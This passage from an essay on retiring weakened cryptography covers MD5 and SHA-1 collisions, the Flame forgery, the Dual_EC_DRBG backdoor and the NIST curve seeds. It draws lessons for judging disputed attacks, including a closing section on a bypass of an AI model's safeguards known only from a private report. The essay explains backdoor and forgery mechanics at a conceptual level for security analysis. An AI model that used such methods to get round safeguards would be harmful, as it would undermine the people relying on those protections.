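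DeepMind did not factor a 1024-bit key, recover a private key or attack a live system. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Organisations that followed NIST's rule had also already removed most of the danger, because the forgery needs a device that signs with a 1024-bit key. Once that device is retired, an attacker can forge a signature only if they have already collected the 4 billion answers from it. However, NIST still allows people to check old 1024-bit signatures, and cheaper factoring would eventually make those checks worthless.

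### Whether attacks only get better

Cryptographers often justify retiring a system early with the saying that attacks only get better. For a fixed system, the number of operations required by the best known attack can fall but never rise, because earlier attacks remain known. The saying applies less well to AI safeguards, because a company can change them after an attack.

Even for a cipher, the principle predicts only the direction in which *C* will change, not how fast. *C* may stay flat for decades, as it nearly has for AES, or drop without warning. HAWK, the signature scheme that Claude Mythos attacked, was a candidate for a NIST standard and had survived two years of expert review. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the attack cut the work of breaking HAWK's smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, and that HAWK's designers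 withdrew the scheme. They could have doubled the key size, but Anthropic noted that this would have removed many of HAWK's advantages. Withdrawal was also easy because HAWK was not yet a standard.

The principle alone therefore cannot justify retiring a system, because it would justify retiring every cipher immediately. The decision also requires an estimate of when the attack will become affordable and a reason why waiting until then would be too late. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the second condition as an inequality. Let *s* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *m* the years needed to switch systems and *t* the years until the attack becomes practical. If *s* + *m* is greater than *t*, some secrets will be exposed unless the switch starts earlier, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once the attack is practical. Waiting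 for a public demonstration is also risky because the first to succeed may not disclose it, and an intelligence agency would have strong reasons not to.

Quantum computers, which would factor large numbers far faster than ordinary machines, are the main current test of this reasoning. No existing one can break 2048-bit RSA, but estimates of how many qubits, the basic units of such a machine, would be needed have fallen steeply. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* puts the estimate at a billion in 2012 and 20 million in 2019. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, reduced it to less than a million, though the calculation would take up to a week instead of eight hours. By 2026 the lowest estimate was 10,000, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. These estimates are for machines nobody has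 built, so they resemble Diffie and Hellman's design more than the machine EFF built.

The US government is acting before an attack has been demonstrated. An executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to finish moving to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up, warning that adversaries were already storing encrypted data. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies supported the move, according to Chan (2026), in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears*. Experts in *Cybersecurity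 experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but also advised businesses to move quickly.

Mosca's inequality supports them where secrets must last for decades and equipment is slow to replace. It is less clear that the replacements are safe. Some of the new standards rely on mathematical structures called lattices, and days before the agencies' warning Anthropic published theoretical results that it said "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The company saw no practical consequences for current systems, and the NSA left the lattice standards unchanged. That is reasonable while the attack remains theoretical, but the doubt about lattices makes moving to the new standards riskier than moving from 1024-bit to 2048-bit RSA, when users kept an algorithm they already knew.

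## Warning signs and the cost of delay: MD5 and SHA-1

NIST retired 1024-bit RSA keys based on a forecast, before anyone had publicly factored one. The move away from the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 was less orderly. Researchers published collisions for both while much software still relied on them, and spies used an MD5 collision to forge a signature.

Valerie Aurora's *Lifetimes of popular cryptographic hashes* charts eleven hash functions and families from publication to collapse and includes a half-joking table of how people react at each stage. In the table, when researchers find a serious weakness, experts consider a full break inevitable and programmers start to migrate, while amateurs point out that "no actual collisions have been found". After the first collision, the amateurs explain that simple collisions are useless. Each remark was roughly true of MD5 for years, which made it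 easy to put off replacing it.

### MD5 and the forged authority

The cryptographer Ron Rivest designed MD5 in 1991 for use in digital signatures. In *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, Rivest (1992) conjectured that nobody could feasibly find a collision, meaning two messages with the same hash. MD5's 128-bit output limits its strength against collisions to at most 64 bits.

MD5 splits a message into 512-bit blocks. It starts with a fixed 128-bit state, and its compression function mixes each block into that state in turn. The state after the last block is the hash. In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers got the compression function to give the same output from two different starting states. RSA Laboratories, the research division of a security company, responded with a note, *On "Pseudocollisions" in the MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* (Kaliski and Robshaw, 1993).

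On 2 May 1996 Hans Dobbertin of the German Information Security Agency published a more worrying result. He had found two different inputs for which MD5's compression function gave the same output from the same starting state. This was not a collision for MD5 itself, because Dobbertin had chosen the starting state and MD5 always begins from a fixed one. Visser explained the finding to other internet users that month in *Collisions in the MD5 compression function* and thought that new versions of the encryption program PGP should replace MD5. RSA Laboratories ran Dobbertin's article, *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack* (1996), on the front page of its summer newsletter. SHA-1 was already available, but MD5 remained the usual choice for signing certificates.

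Eight years later, in August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented a collision for the full MD5. Experts disagreed about what to do, much as they do about a contested bypass. Schneier (2004), in *Cryptanalysis of MD5 and SHA*, wrote that the new results on hash functions were not "cause for alarm", though he thought it was probably time for a new standard. Six months later, Lenstra (2005), in *Further progress in hashing cryptanalysis*, advised authorities to stop using MD5 in certificates unless they had verified that other controls made up for its weakness.

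The doubts about its seriousness had a technical basis. Wang's method produced pairs of messages of the form

MD5(*P* ‖ *C* ‖ *S*) = MD5(*P* ‖ *C*′ ‖ *S*),

where ‖ means that one piece follows another. The opening *P* and the ending *S* had to be the same in both messages. Only *C* and *C*′ differed, and they looked like random data that the attacker could not control. In 2005 Lenstra, Wang and Benne de Weger hid such blocks in the public keys of two certificates, where random-looking data is normal. But both certificates named the same holder, so an attacker could not use them to impersonate anyone else.

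Marc Stevens removed this limitation in 2007 with a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different openings, *P* and *P*′, and then computes blocks that make them collide:

MD5(*P* ‖ *C* ‖ *S*) = MD5(*P*′ ‖ *C*′ ‖ *S*).

Once the blocks have made the running states equal, adding the same ending to both messages keeps the states equal. In an ordinary collision, the two messages differ only in gibberish. A chosen-prefix collision takes more computing but is much more dangerous, because one message can name the attacker and the other a bank, and a signature on either is valid for both.

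The attacker still had to know the exact contents of a certificate before an authority signed it, including a serial number and dates that the authority chose. Experts thought this would be hard. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) describes how the team did it. They collected about 30,000 website certificates from authorities that the Firefox browser trusted and found that some 9,000 had MD5 signatures. One company, RapidSSL, had issued 97% of these. It processed orders automatically, exactly six seconds after the customer's final click, and numbered its certificates in sequence, so the team could predict the dates and the serial number.

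They then prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was an ordinary certificate for their own website. The other described its holder as a certification authority, entitled to issue certificates to anyone. They hid the collision blocks in the public key of the ordinary certificate and in a comment field that browsers ignore in the other. Each collision took more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles about 18 hours, followed by three to ten hours on a PC. The first three attempts failed because the certificate arrived a second late or another customer took the expected serial number. On the fourth weekend, RapidSSL signed the ordinary certificate with exactly the predicted contents. The team copied the signature onto the other certificate, where it was just as valid because RapidSSL had signed only the hash.

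They could have issued a certificate for any website, and browsers would have displayed the usual padlock. A bank could not have protected itself by switching to a better hash function, because the forged authority could still certify a fake version of its site. The certificates had cost the team $657 in total. To prevent misuse, they gave the forged authority an expiry date in 2004 and at first withheld the details of their method.

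The official response took days. Verisign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped signing RapidSSL certificates with MD5 as soon as the team announced its results on 30 December 2008. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, declared MD5 "cryptographically broken and unsuitable for further use". According to the Dutch research institute CWI, where Stevens worked, the demonstration persuaded Microsoft and several governments to bar certification authorities from signing with MD5 starting 15 January 2009.

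An authority could also have blocked this attack while still using MD5 by choosing serial numbers at random, so that nobody could predict the certificate and prepare a collision. TC TrustCenter, a German authority that still used MD5, was safe because it did this and had stopped processing orders automatically. Sotirov and colleagues nevertheless called random serial numbers a band-aid that worked only because the certificate format happened to put the serial number near the beginning.

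The researchers left open what to do about MD5 certificates already in circulation. Any of them might be a forgery, and since a forger can backdate a certificate, its date can't rule that out. But forgery was unlikely, and replacing them all would be expensive. Most software continued to accept MD5 signatures.

### Flame

In May 2012 the Iranian computer emergency team and two security laboratories, Kaspersky and CrySyS, found a spying program called Flame on computers in the Middle East, most of them in Iran. It recorded keystrokes, Skype conversations and microphone audio. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, say that malware experts were nearly certain a state had developed it, and cite a Washington Post report that it was a joint American and Israeli project.

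Flame spread from an infected machine by posing as the Windows Update service and offering other computers on the same network a copy of itself as a security update. Windows accepted the update because it carried a valid signature that led back to Microsoft. In *Flame certificates collisions oh my* (2012), Matthew Green thought this might be the first real use of an MD5 certificate collision.

The forgery resembled the 2008 one. Microsoft's Terminal Server Licensing, a licensing service for business customers, automatically issued certificates that were still signed with MD5 and had serial numbers outsiders could predict. In February 2010 Flame's makers obtained one of these certificates and transferred its signature to a forged certificate that could sign Windows software. By then the public had known about MD5 collisions for five and a half years and about Dobbertin's result for almost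 14. Sotirov and colleagues had announced their forged authority 14 months earlier, and Stevens' team had published code for the attack in June 2009, believing that certificate authorities no longer used MD5.

Microsoft had worked since at least 2008 to move new signatures from MD5 to better hash functions, but it overlooked the licensing service, which still used MD5. Microsoft's software also continued to accept MD5 signatures so that old ones would remain valid, which meant the oversight in one service endangered computers everywhere.

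The attack did not require extraordinary resources. Fillinger and Stevens estimate that each collision attempt took about 2⁴⁹·³ operations, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. Finishing an attempt in three days would take about 560 cores, which Fillinger and Stevens considered within reach of a university research group. At two cents per core-hour, an attempt would cost $800, though computing was more expensive in 2010 and the attackers probably needed many attempts. Their variant of the attack was less efficient than the published one, which CWI took as a sign that they may have started work before the published attack's code came out in June 2009. If so, keeping that code secret for longer would not have stopped them.

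Flame is strong evidence that delay can be harmful, but MD5 was not the only problem. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) shows that a licensing certificate could already sign software for versions of Windows older than Vista without a collision. The attackers needed the collision to remove a field that would have made newer versions reject the certificate. Retiring MD5 in time would therefore have protected computers running Vista or later from this forgery, but older ones would have remained exposed. A state determined to spy on these targets might also have found another way in.

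On 3 June 2012, just six days after Flame became public, Microsoft issued an emergency update that invalidated every certification authority connected with the licensing service, past and present, instead of only the certificates Flame had used. Microsoft said this was the fastest way to protect the most customers, and it was worried about imitators who could attack older systems without a collision. Customers kept the licences they had bought. But the withdrawal came 27 months after the forgery, too late for the people Flame had already spied on. The replacement certificates used SHA-1, which researchers had known how to break in theory since 2005.

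### SHA-1

SHA-1 has a similar design to MD5 but a longer output, and NIST had made it a federal standard in 1995. In February 2005 Wang and her colleagues announced an attack that would find a collision in about 2⁶⁹ operations instead of 2⁸⁰, or about 2,000 times fewer. By October the estimate was down to 2⁶³, Schneier reported in *NIST Hash Workshop Liveblogging (1)*. NIST had called that workshop in response to the attack, and 180 cryptographers came. In March 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical. After 2010 they were to use its successor, SHA-2, which had been available since 2001.

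This was a prompt response to a theoretical break, but the move took far longer than planned. According to Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, NIST finally forbade new SHA-1 signatures at the end of 2013. The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for website certificates, did not decide to phase out these signatures until October 2014, with 2016 as the cut-off. The phase-out left some users of old devices behind.

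The lack of an actual collision encouraged delay. Researchers in Graz, Austria, started a search on volunteers' computers in mid-2007 and had completed less than a tenth of it after 18 months. Other groups published lower estimates of the computation needed, some of which their colleagues disputed. In October 2015 a team found a collision in SHA-1's compression function, but the two inputs began from different states. Dobbertin's result for MD5 had been stronger because both of his inputs began from the same state. *Finding collisions for SHA-1* (Karpman, 2018) dates the first public collision for the whole function to 15 January 2017.

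The team, from CWI and Google, called the attack SHAttered and announced it that February. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, put the work at 2⁶³·¹ operations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor and 100 years on a single GPU. On their website, Stevens, Karpman and colleagues say that a brute-force attack on SHA-1 would have taken 12 million GPUs a year, compared with 110 GPUs for SHAttered, and that an MD5 collision took one smartphone 30 seconds. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* puts the cost of SHAttered on rented machines at $110,000.

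The collision took almost exactly as much computation as Wang had estimated in 2005. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, the same attack would have cost about $20 million in 2005, as much as Diffie and Hellman's machine for breaking DES. This rough figure suggests that an attacker with a government's budget could have produced a collision many years before the public saw one. *The first collision for full SHA-1* nevertheless attributes the reluctance to replace SHA-1 largely to the belief that a collision was impractical.

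In 2020 Leurent and Peyrin published the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1. The computation ran for two months on 900 rented GPUs and cost $75,000, partly because of wasted time and high rental prices. They estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000, and that an ordinary collision now cost $11,000, a tenth of the 2017 figure. The chosen-prefix attack had become cheaper mainly because of better mathematics. An earlier method needed about 2⁷⁷·¹ operations, which would have cost some $600 million at the same rental prices. A later one needed 2⁶⁷·¹, or about $600,000, and the new attack needed 2⁶³·⁴. Anyone relying on the $600 million figure would have badly overestimated how long SHA-1 signatures would stay safe.

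Leurent and Peyrin used the collision against PGP, whose users sign each other's keys to confirm who owns them. They made two keys with the same SHA-1 hash, one in the attacker's name and one in the victim's. If somebody checked the attacker's identity and signed the first key, the signature was also valid for the second, and the attacker could sign documents as the victim. A single collision was enough to target many victims. By October 2019, the researchers had warned the developers of GnuPG, the main free version of PGP, and a release in November stopped accepting new identity signatures made with SHA-1.

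Many other systems had not changed. About 3% of the million most popular websites still chose SHA-1 to sign the opening exchange of a secure connection, and some authorities would still sell a SHA-1 certificate. On 15 December 2022 NIST announced that it would remove SHA-1 from its standard and end all remaining uses by 31 December 2030, almost 26 years after Wang's attack. After that date, federal agencies may not buy products that include it. NIST advised everyone to switch as soon as possible, but gave manufacturers eight years to submit new versions of their products for approval.

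There is no well-known case of criminals or spies using a SHA-1 collision, probably in part because modern browsers had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates before the chosen-prefix attack became affordable. SHA-1 was also much harder to attack. The chosen-prefix attack of 2020 took several thousand times as many operations as the one on MD5 in 2008, so the people who planned the transition cannot take all the credit for the good outcome.

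### How much warning each sign gave

The two histories contain five kinds of warning sign: a break of a component or a reduced version, a falling estimate of what a full attack would cost, a first demonstration, a useful forgery, and use by an attacker. The order differed between the two functions. MD5 went straight from a broken component to a working collision, whereas the cost estimates for SHA-1 came a decade before the collision in its compression function.

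| Interval | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Broken component to first attack on the whole function | 8 years 3 months (May 1996 to August 2004), or about 11 years from the weaker result of 1993 | Reverse order: the attack came 10 years 8 months earlier (February 2005, October 2015) |
| First attack on the whole function to first public collision | None (both in August 2004) | 12 years (February 2005 to February 2017) |
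| First public collision to useful forgery | 4 years 4 months (August 2004 to December 2008) | About 3 years (February 2017 to 2020) |
| Useful forgery to use by an attacker | 1 year 2 months (December 2008 to February 2010) | No known use |
| Use by an attacker to discovery | 2 years 3 months (February 2010 to May 2012) | No known use |

A useful forgery came too late to be the signal for retiring MD5. Microsoft was already replacing MD5 when Sotirov and colleagues announced their forgery, and had still not finished 14 months later. Waiting for evidence of misuse would have been worse, because Flame's forgery stayed secret for more than two years. The first collision was a much better signal, because an organisation that began removing MD5 then, in August 2004, had five and a half years before Flame's makers forged their certificate.

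Earlier signs give more time but are less reliable. NIST launched a competition for a new hash function, SHA-3, in 2007, when it saw no specific reason to expect a practical attack on SHA-2. According to Aurora, researchers published the first reduction in SHA-2's strength a year later. NIST still recommends SHA-2. A rule requiring withdrawal for any weakness would have forced everyone to abandon a sound function. NIST instead kept SHA-2 in service and prepared a successor, which would make a later withdrawal quicker if needed.

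Two related functions are too few to establish a timetable, and the table can include only attacks that somebody published or discovered. Still, MD5's history is a good argument for starting to migrate no later than the first demonstrated attack, even if nobody can yet do harm with it. Once a harmful version appeared, large organisations had too little time to find every place they used MD5.

### Withdrawal by use

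Collisions did not endanger everything that relied on MD5 and SHA-1. One exception was HMAC, which checks that a message comes from somebody who shares a secret key with the recipient. It hashes the key along with the message, so an attacker without the key cannot compute hashes and look for two that match. Collisions are also little help to an attacker who wants to replace a document that somebody else has already written, because the replacement must match that document's hash. For an ideal 128-bit function, this takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, compared with about 2⁶⁴ to find any two inputs with the same hash.

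This is a fair objection to abandoning a hash function completely after the first collision. In 2005 Lenstra advised the owners of existing systems to check which of these properties they needed, and Hoffman and Schneier (2013), in *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols*, sorted internet protocols by whether collision attacks affect them. NIST's 2006 policy made the distinction official. It ended SHA-1 for signatures after 2010 but still allowed it for HMAC, key derivation and random number generation. The policy let agencies concentrate on the dangerous uses first, and it has held up well. Fourteen years later Leurent and Peyrin still considered HMAC with SHA-1 "relatively safe".

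Withdrawing a hash function from some uses but not others requires someone to judge correctly which uses are unsafe. Electric Coin Co.'s *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions* compares Verisign's MD5 certificates with Git, which tracks changes to software and identifies files by their SHA-1 hashes. Git's developers believed that a collision alone would not expose users to attack, but nobody had proved it. Git later added a tool by Stevens and a colleague that recognises files made with known collision techniques. The tool also caught Leurent and Peyrin's attack, so this patch has worked better than most, but it protects only software that runs it.

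Software that keeps an old function for safe purposes may still accept it for dangerous ones. If both ends of a connection support SHA-1 signatures, an attacker in the middle may be able to force them to use one, even if they would normally choose something better. Leurent and Peyrin therefore recommended removing SHA-1 everywhere, including from HMAC, because good replacements had been available for years.

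The riskiest exception is the one for old signatures. NIST let agencies keep verifying SHA-1 signatures after they had stopped making them, which is convenient for archives. Microsoft's software accepted MD5 signatures for the same reason, and Flame's makers exploited this. A verifier cannot tell from a signature alone whether it was made before the attack became practical or forged later with a false date. Accepting old signatures is safe only with separate, trustworthy evidence of when they were made, such as a copy that an archive has held since before the first collision.

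## What to do while an attack is disputed

Anyone could confirm the MD5 and SHA-1 collisions by hashing two files, so experts argued only about how much they mattered. Other attacks are harder to check. An attack is contested when informed people disagree about it after seeing the available evidence. They may disagree about whether it works, for example when it is a long proof that few people can follow. They may agree that it works but disagree about whether it matters. Or they may disagree about whom to believe, since a critic may be promoting a rival product and a defender may know more than they admit. Doubts about someone's honesty are especially hard to resolve because that person often has the best evidence.

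### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers for its keys. It usually collects a little true randomness, for instance from hardware, and stretches it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom generator. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can compute all its later output, including the keys. NIST standardised four such generators in June 2006, and one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC), came from the NSA.

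Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding them. The expression *sP* means the point *P* added to itself *s* times. Computing *sP* from *s* is easy, but finding *s* from *P* and *sP* is infeasible. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. If *s*₁ is the generator's secret state and *x*( ) stands for the first coordinate of a point, each step computes

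output: *r*₁ = *x*(*s*₁*Q*)

next state: *s*₂ = *x*(*s*₁*P*)

and releases *r*₁ without its first 16 bits.

On these curves *P* is always some multiple of *Q*, so there is a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Nobody can feasibly work out *d* from the two points alone. But a designer who made *Q* by multiplying *P* by a number of their own choosing can calculate *d* easily. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how that designer could use it. They would see one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recover the point *s*₁*Q*. Multiplying it by *d* gives

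*d*(*s*₁*Q*) = *s*₁(*dQ*) = *s*₁*P*,

and the first coordinate of *s*₁*P* is the generator's next state. From then on the designer could predict everything the generator produced.

Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not know *d* for the official points, so they replaced *Q* with a point for which they did. *On the Possibility of a Back Door* reports that 32 bytes of output identified the state in every experiment. The researchers said they were not accusing NIST of deliberately building in a back door, because they did not know how *Q* was chosen. Their demonstration proved that Dual_EC could have a back door, but it could not show whether anyone knew *d* for the official points.

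Some of the people writing the standard had known of the problem for years. In October 2004 NIST's John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence the public key for "some random private key". Another way of generating *Q* would have made it much harder for the designers to know *d*, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had blocked the idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered. Niels Ferguson, one of the two Microsoft researchers, reported the attack to a standards committee in 2005. The NSA responded that it had generated the points in a "secure, classified way".

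In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey recalls that the back door "didn't seem like a real threat" to the committee. He writes that the obvious solution was to replace the NSA's points with new ones generated in a verifiably random way, but at least one vendor had already built a product with the NSA's points. The committee instead patched the standard by allowing users to generate their own. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the NIST standard advised against using this option and ruled out federal certification for any product that used it. Kelsey knew of nobody who had used it.

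NIST could have rejected Dual_EC without judging the NSA's motives. In the spring of 2006, before the standard was final, two groups of academics showed that the generator's output was detectably biased. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, acknowledges that this violated NIST's own requirements. Dual_EC was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, noted that swapping one generator for another is easy and advised people not to use this one "under any circumstances". NIST told him it was not withdrawing the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would. That made withdrawal depend on evidence that only someone with those numbers could provide.

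On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Times, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. The same month NIST (2013) strongly recommended that people stop using Dual_EC "pending the resolution of the security concerns".

Cryptographers had considered Dual_EC dead since 2007, but it turned out to be available in dozens of commercial software libraries. It was the default generator in BSAFE, an RSA Security product. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default.

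Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven colleagues then tested how useful the back door would be against TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Like Shumow and Ferguson, they used points for which they knew *d*. A cluster of 16 processors broke a connection made with one version of BSAFE in about two seconds and with another in at most 64 minutes. Breaking a connection made with Microsoft's library took up to three hours if the attacker had seen only that one. The team posted these results in April 2014. A month later Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and recover real data, and that no one had done it yet.

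NIST dropped Dual_EC from its draft standard in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). The final version followed in June 2015, almost eight years after the Microsoft demonstration, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. Nobody has published *d* for the official points, so the case against the NSA, though strong, still rests on documents and the agency's behavior rather than on a direct demonstration such as a hash collision.

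Ron Rivest, the designer of MD5, helped review the affair for NIST. In Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, he suggested that the direct damage may have been small, because few people may have used the generator, but called the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable". Kelsey's own account of what went wrong includes NIST's reliance on the NSA for expertise that NIST lacked, and a committee that ignored or minimised outside criticism.

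### The unexplained curve seeds

The NSA had also supplied unexplained numbers for a much more important standard. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, and the certificates of much of the web now depend on them. The SHA-1 hash of a 20-byte number, called a seed, fixes part of each curve's equation. This stops a designer from simply picking a curve, but a designer who knew of a secret weakness could try different seeds until one produced a weak curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) estimates how much effort such sabotage would take, but does not judge which standards, if any, were sabotaged.

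The best available explanation, which sounded like a joke, was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a sentence such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording. In 2015 the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that outside researchers had missed for more than 15 years. Two years later Bernstein and Lange described to them a technique that could have exploited a choice among about 2⁷⁰ seeds to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves. Sceptics had a reason to discount the warning because Bernstein had designed a competing curve, but that did not make it wrong.

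The origin of the seeds became known in October 2026. A team at Anthropic worked it out with the company's AI and claimed a bounty that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had announced three years before (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). The NSA had started a standard random number function from the computer's clock, taken the output 20 bytes at a time, and tested each piece as a seed until one gave a valid curve. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

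Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure independently to check the claim. He also calculated how much room it left for manipulation. Suppose the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so the agency had

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰

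options, about a trillion times fewer than Bernstein and Lange's technique needed. A saboteur with a billion tries could expect to find a weak curve only if at least one curve in a billion were weak.

The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. For P-256, the 876th candidate would also have worked. Valsorda's factor of 16 more than allows for the skipped seeds, so they do not make the theory of a hidden weakness plausible.

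### What could have told them apart in 2007

By 2007 there was enough public evidence to treat the two cases differently, even though both looked like unexplained constants from an intelligence agency. Shumow and Ferguson had shown how a dishonest designer could exploit Dual_EC, and the simplest way of making *Q* would have given the designer the key automatically. Critics of the curves had to suppose a type of weakness that no outsider had found. The designer of Dual_EC could also choose *Q* freely, whereas the designer of a curve had to generate it through a hash function.

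The two designs also differed in quality. Dual_EC was slow and biased, so there was little legitimate reason to want it. The curves worked well, and in 2015 Kelsey still knew of no significant attack on them. This difference didn't prove anything about intent, since a more careful saboteur could have built a back door into a fast, unbiased generator.

The most useful evidence was the NSA's refusal of a proposal to generate *Q* in a way others could check. An honest designer would have lost little by agreeing. Only a few insiders knew about the refusal before 2014, but NIST was among them, and anyone could have made the same proposal publicly in 2007.

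NIST also did not have to decide whether the NSA was honest. If the critics of Dual_EC were right, the agency could already be reading traffic unnoticed, whereas withdrawing the generator by mistake would only have moved users to a faster one. Replacing the curves would have been far more disruptive, and the case against them was weaker. NIST was right to keep the curves but should have withdrawn Dual_EC, and it knew enough in 2007 to make both decisions.

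### SIKE and two false alarms

SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. On 5 July 2022 NIST chose it for a further round of study in its competition for new standards. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, which broke it. Each SIKE user had a secret map between elliptic curves and had to publish where the map sent certain points. Castryck and Decru combined this information with a theorem from 1997 to recover the map.

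Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, and the largest in less than a day. They released the code, and other researchers soon ran it and made it faster. SIKE's designers accepted the result and advised against any further use. Longer keys would not have fixed the problem, because even the largest version was so easy to break. SIKE was easy to abandon because it was not yet a standard and companies had used it mainly in experiments.

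Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University caused more alarm with a paper of 10 April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*. It described a fast quantum method for a problem closely related to the one behind the lattice systems that NIST was about to standardise. No existing quantum computer was large enough to run the method, so specialists had to check the argument line by line. Eight days later Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step. Chen confirmed it and wrote that he did not know how to fix it.

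Even if Chen had been right, the method as published did not cover the parameters NIST had chosen. Experts could therefore see within days that the paper did not justify an emergency withdrawal, though it might have justified delaying the new standards. NIST published the standards that August.

The XSL attack on AES took longer to refute. In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk described AES as a large system of simple equations and proposed a method for solving it that might take less work than trying every key. Their estimate depended on how many of the equations were independent, and Don Coppersmith, who had helped to design DES, objected that they had counted too many. Nobody could test the attack by running it, because even by their estimate it needed far more computation than any computer could do. In 2005 Carlos Cid and Gaëtan Leurent published an analysis concluding that XSL,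 as described, was not an effective attack on AES. Keeping AES in the meantime was safe whoever was right, because XSL would have been only a theoretical break.

Daniel Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) partly answers how much credence a new claim should get before anyone has checked it. It follows the 69 systems that entered NIST's quantum-resistant cryptography competition in 2017. By late 2023, researchers had broken 48% of them, counting theoretical breaks. Of the systems that survived the first round of review, 25% had since failed. Among those NIST selected for the second round, the figure was 36%, so selection by experts did not guarantee safety.

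These figures make a claimed break of a young system quite believable. They are of little use for judging AES, which has withstood attack for 25 years. They also measure only how often systems fail. Measuring how often claimed attacks are right would require counting the mistaken claims too, including those that specialists dismiss without comment.

### How quickly the disputes closed

| Case | What people disputed | What closed the dispute | Time |
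|---|---|---|---|
| SIKE | Almost nothing | Code that anyone could run | Days |
| Chen's lattice algorithm | Whether it works | An error that Chen confirmed | 8 days |
| XSL | Whether it works | A published analysis of the method | About 3 years |
| Dual_EC | Whether the NSA had the key | Leaked documents | 6 years (August 2007 to September 2013) |
| Curve seeds | Whether the NSA had manipulated them | A procedure that regenerates the seeds | About 26 years after publication |

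A reproducible demonstration can settle a dispute, but does not always. It did for SIKE. It also did for the seeds, where the demonstration cleared the accused but took a long time because nobody had the evidence. It did not for Dual_EC. Anyone could reproduce the 2007 attack with their own points, but Dual_EC stayed in the standard for years because the remaining disagreement was about what the NSA knew.

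Both false alarms ended without any demonstration. Chen's paper set out its argument in numbered steps, so critics could point to the step that failed, and Chen agreed with them. XSL rested on an estimate, and for three years critics mostly countered it with different estimates. A claim is quicker to settle if it specifies exactly what would prove it wrong, even when nobody can run the attack.

These five cases suggest that an authority should find out early what kind of evidence is missing, though five famous cases can't show how long a typical dispute lasts. Waiting made sense with Chen's paper because specialists had everything they needed to check it, but with Dual_EC it was pointless unless the NSA cooperated or someone leaked the missing evidence.

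### A bypass in a private report

When a bypass is known only from a private report, outsiders cannot rerun it, so they have to decide whom to believe even about simple facts. Amazon's report on Fable 5 put them in this position. Publishing the method would let others check the bypass, but would also give attackers the method. Cryptographers rarely face so severe a problem, because they can often publish a result that proves an attack works, such as two colliding files, without explaining how they got it. A transcript of a model's answer proves much less, since anyone can edit it.

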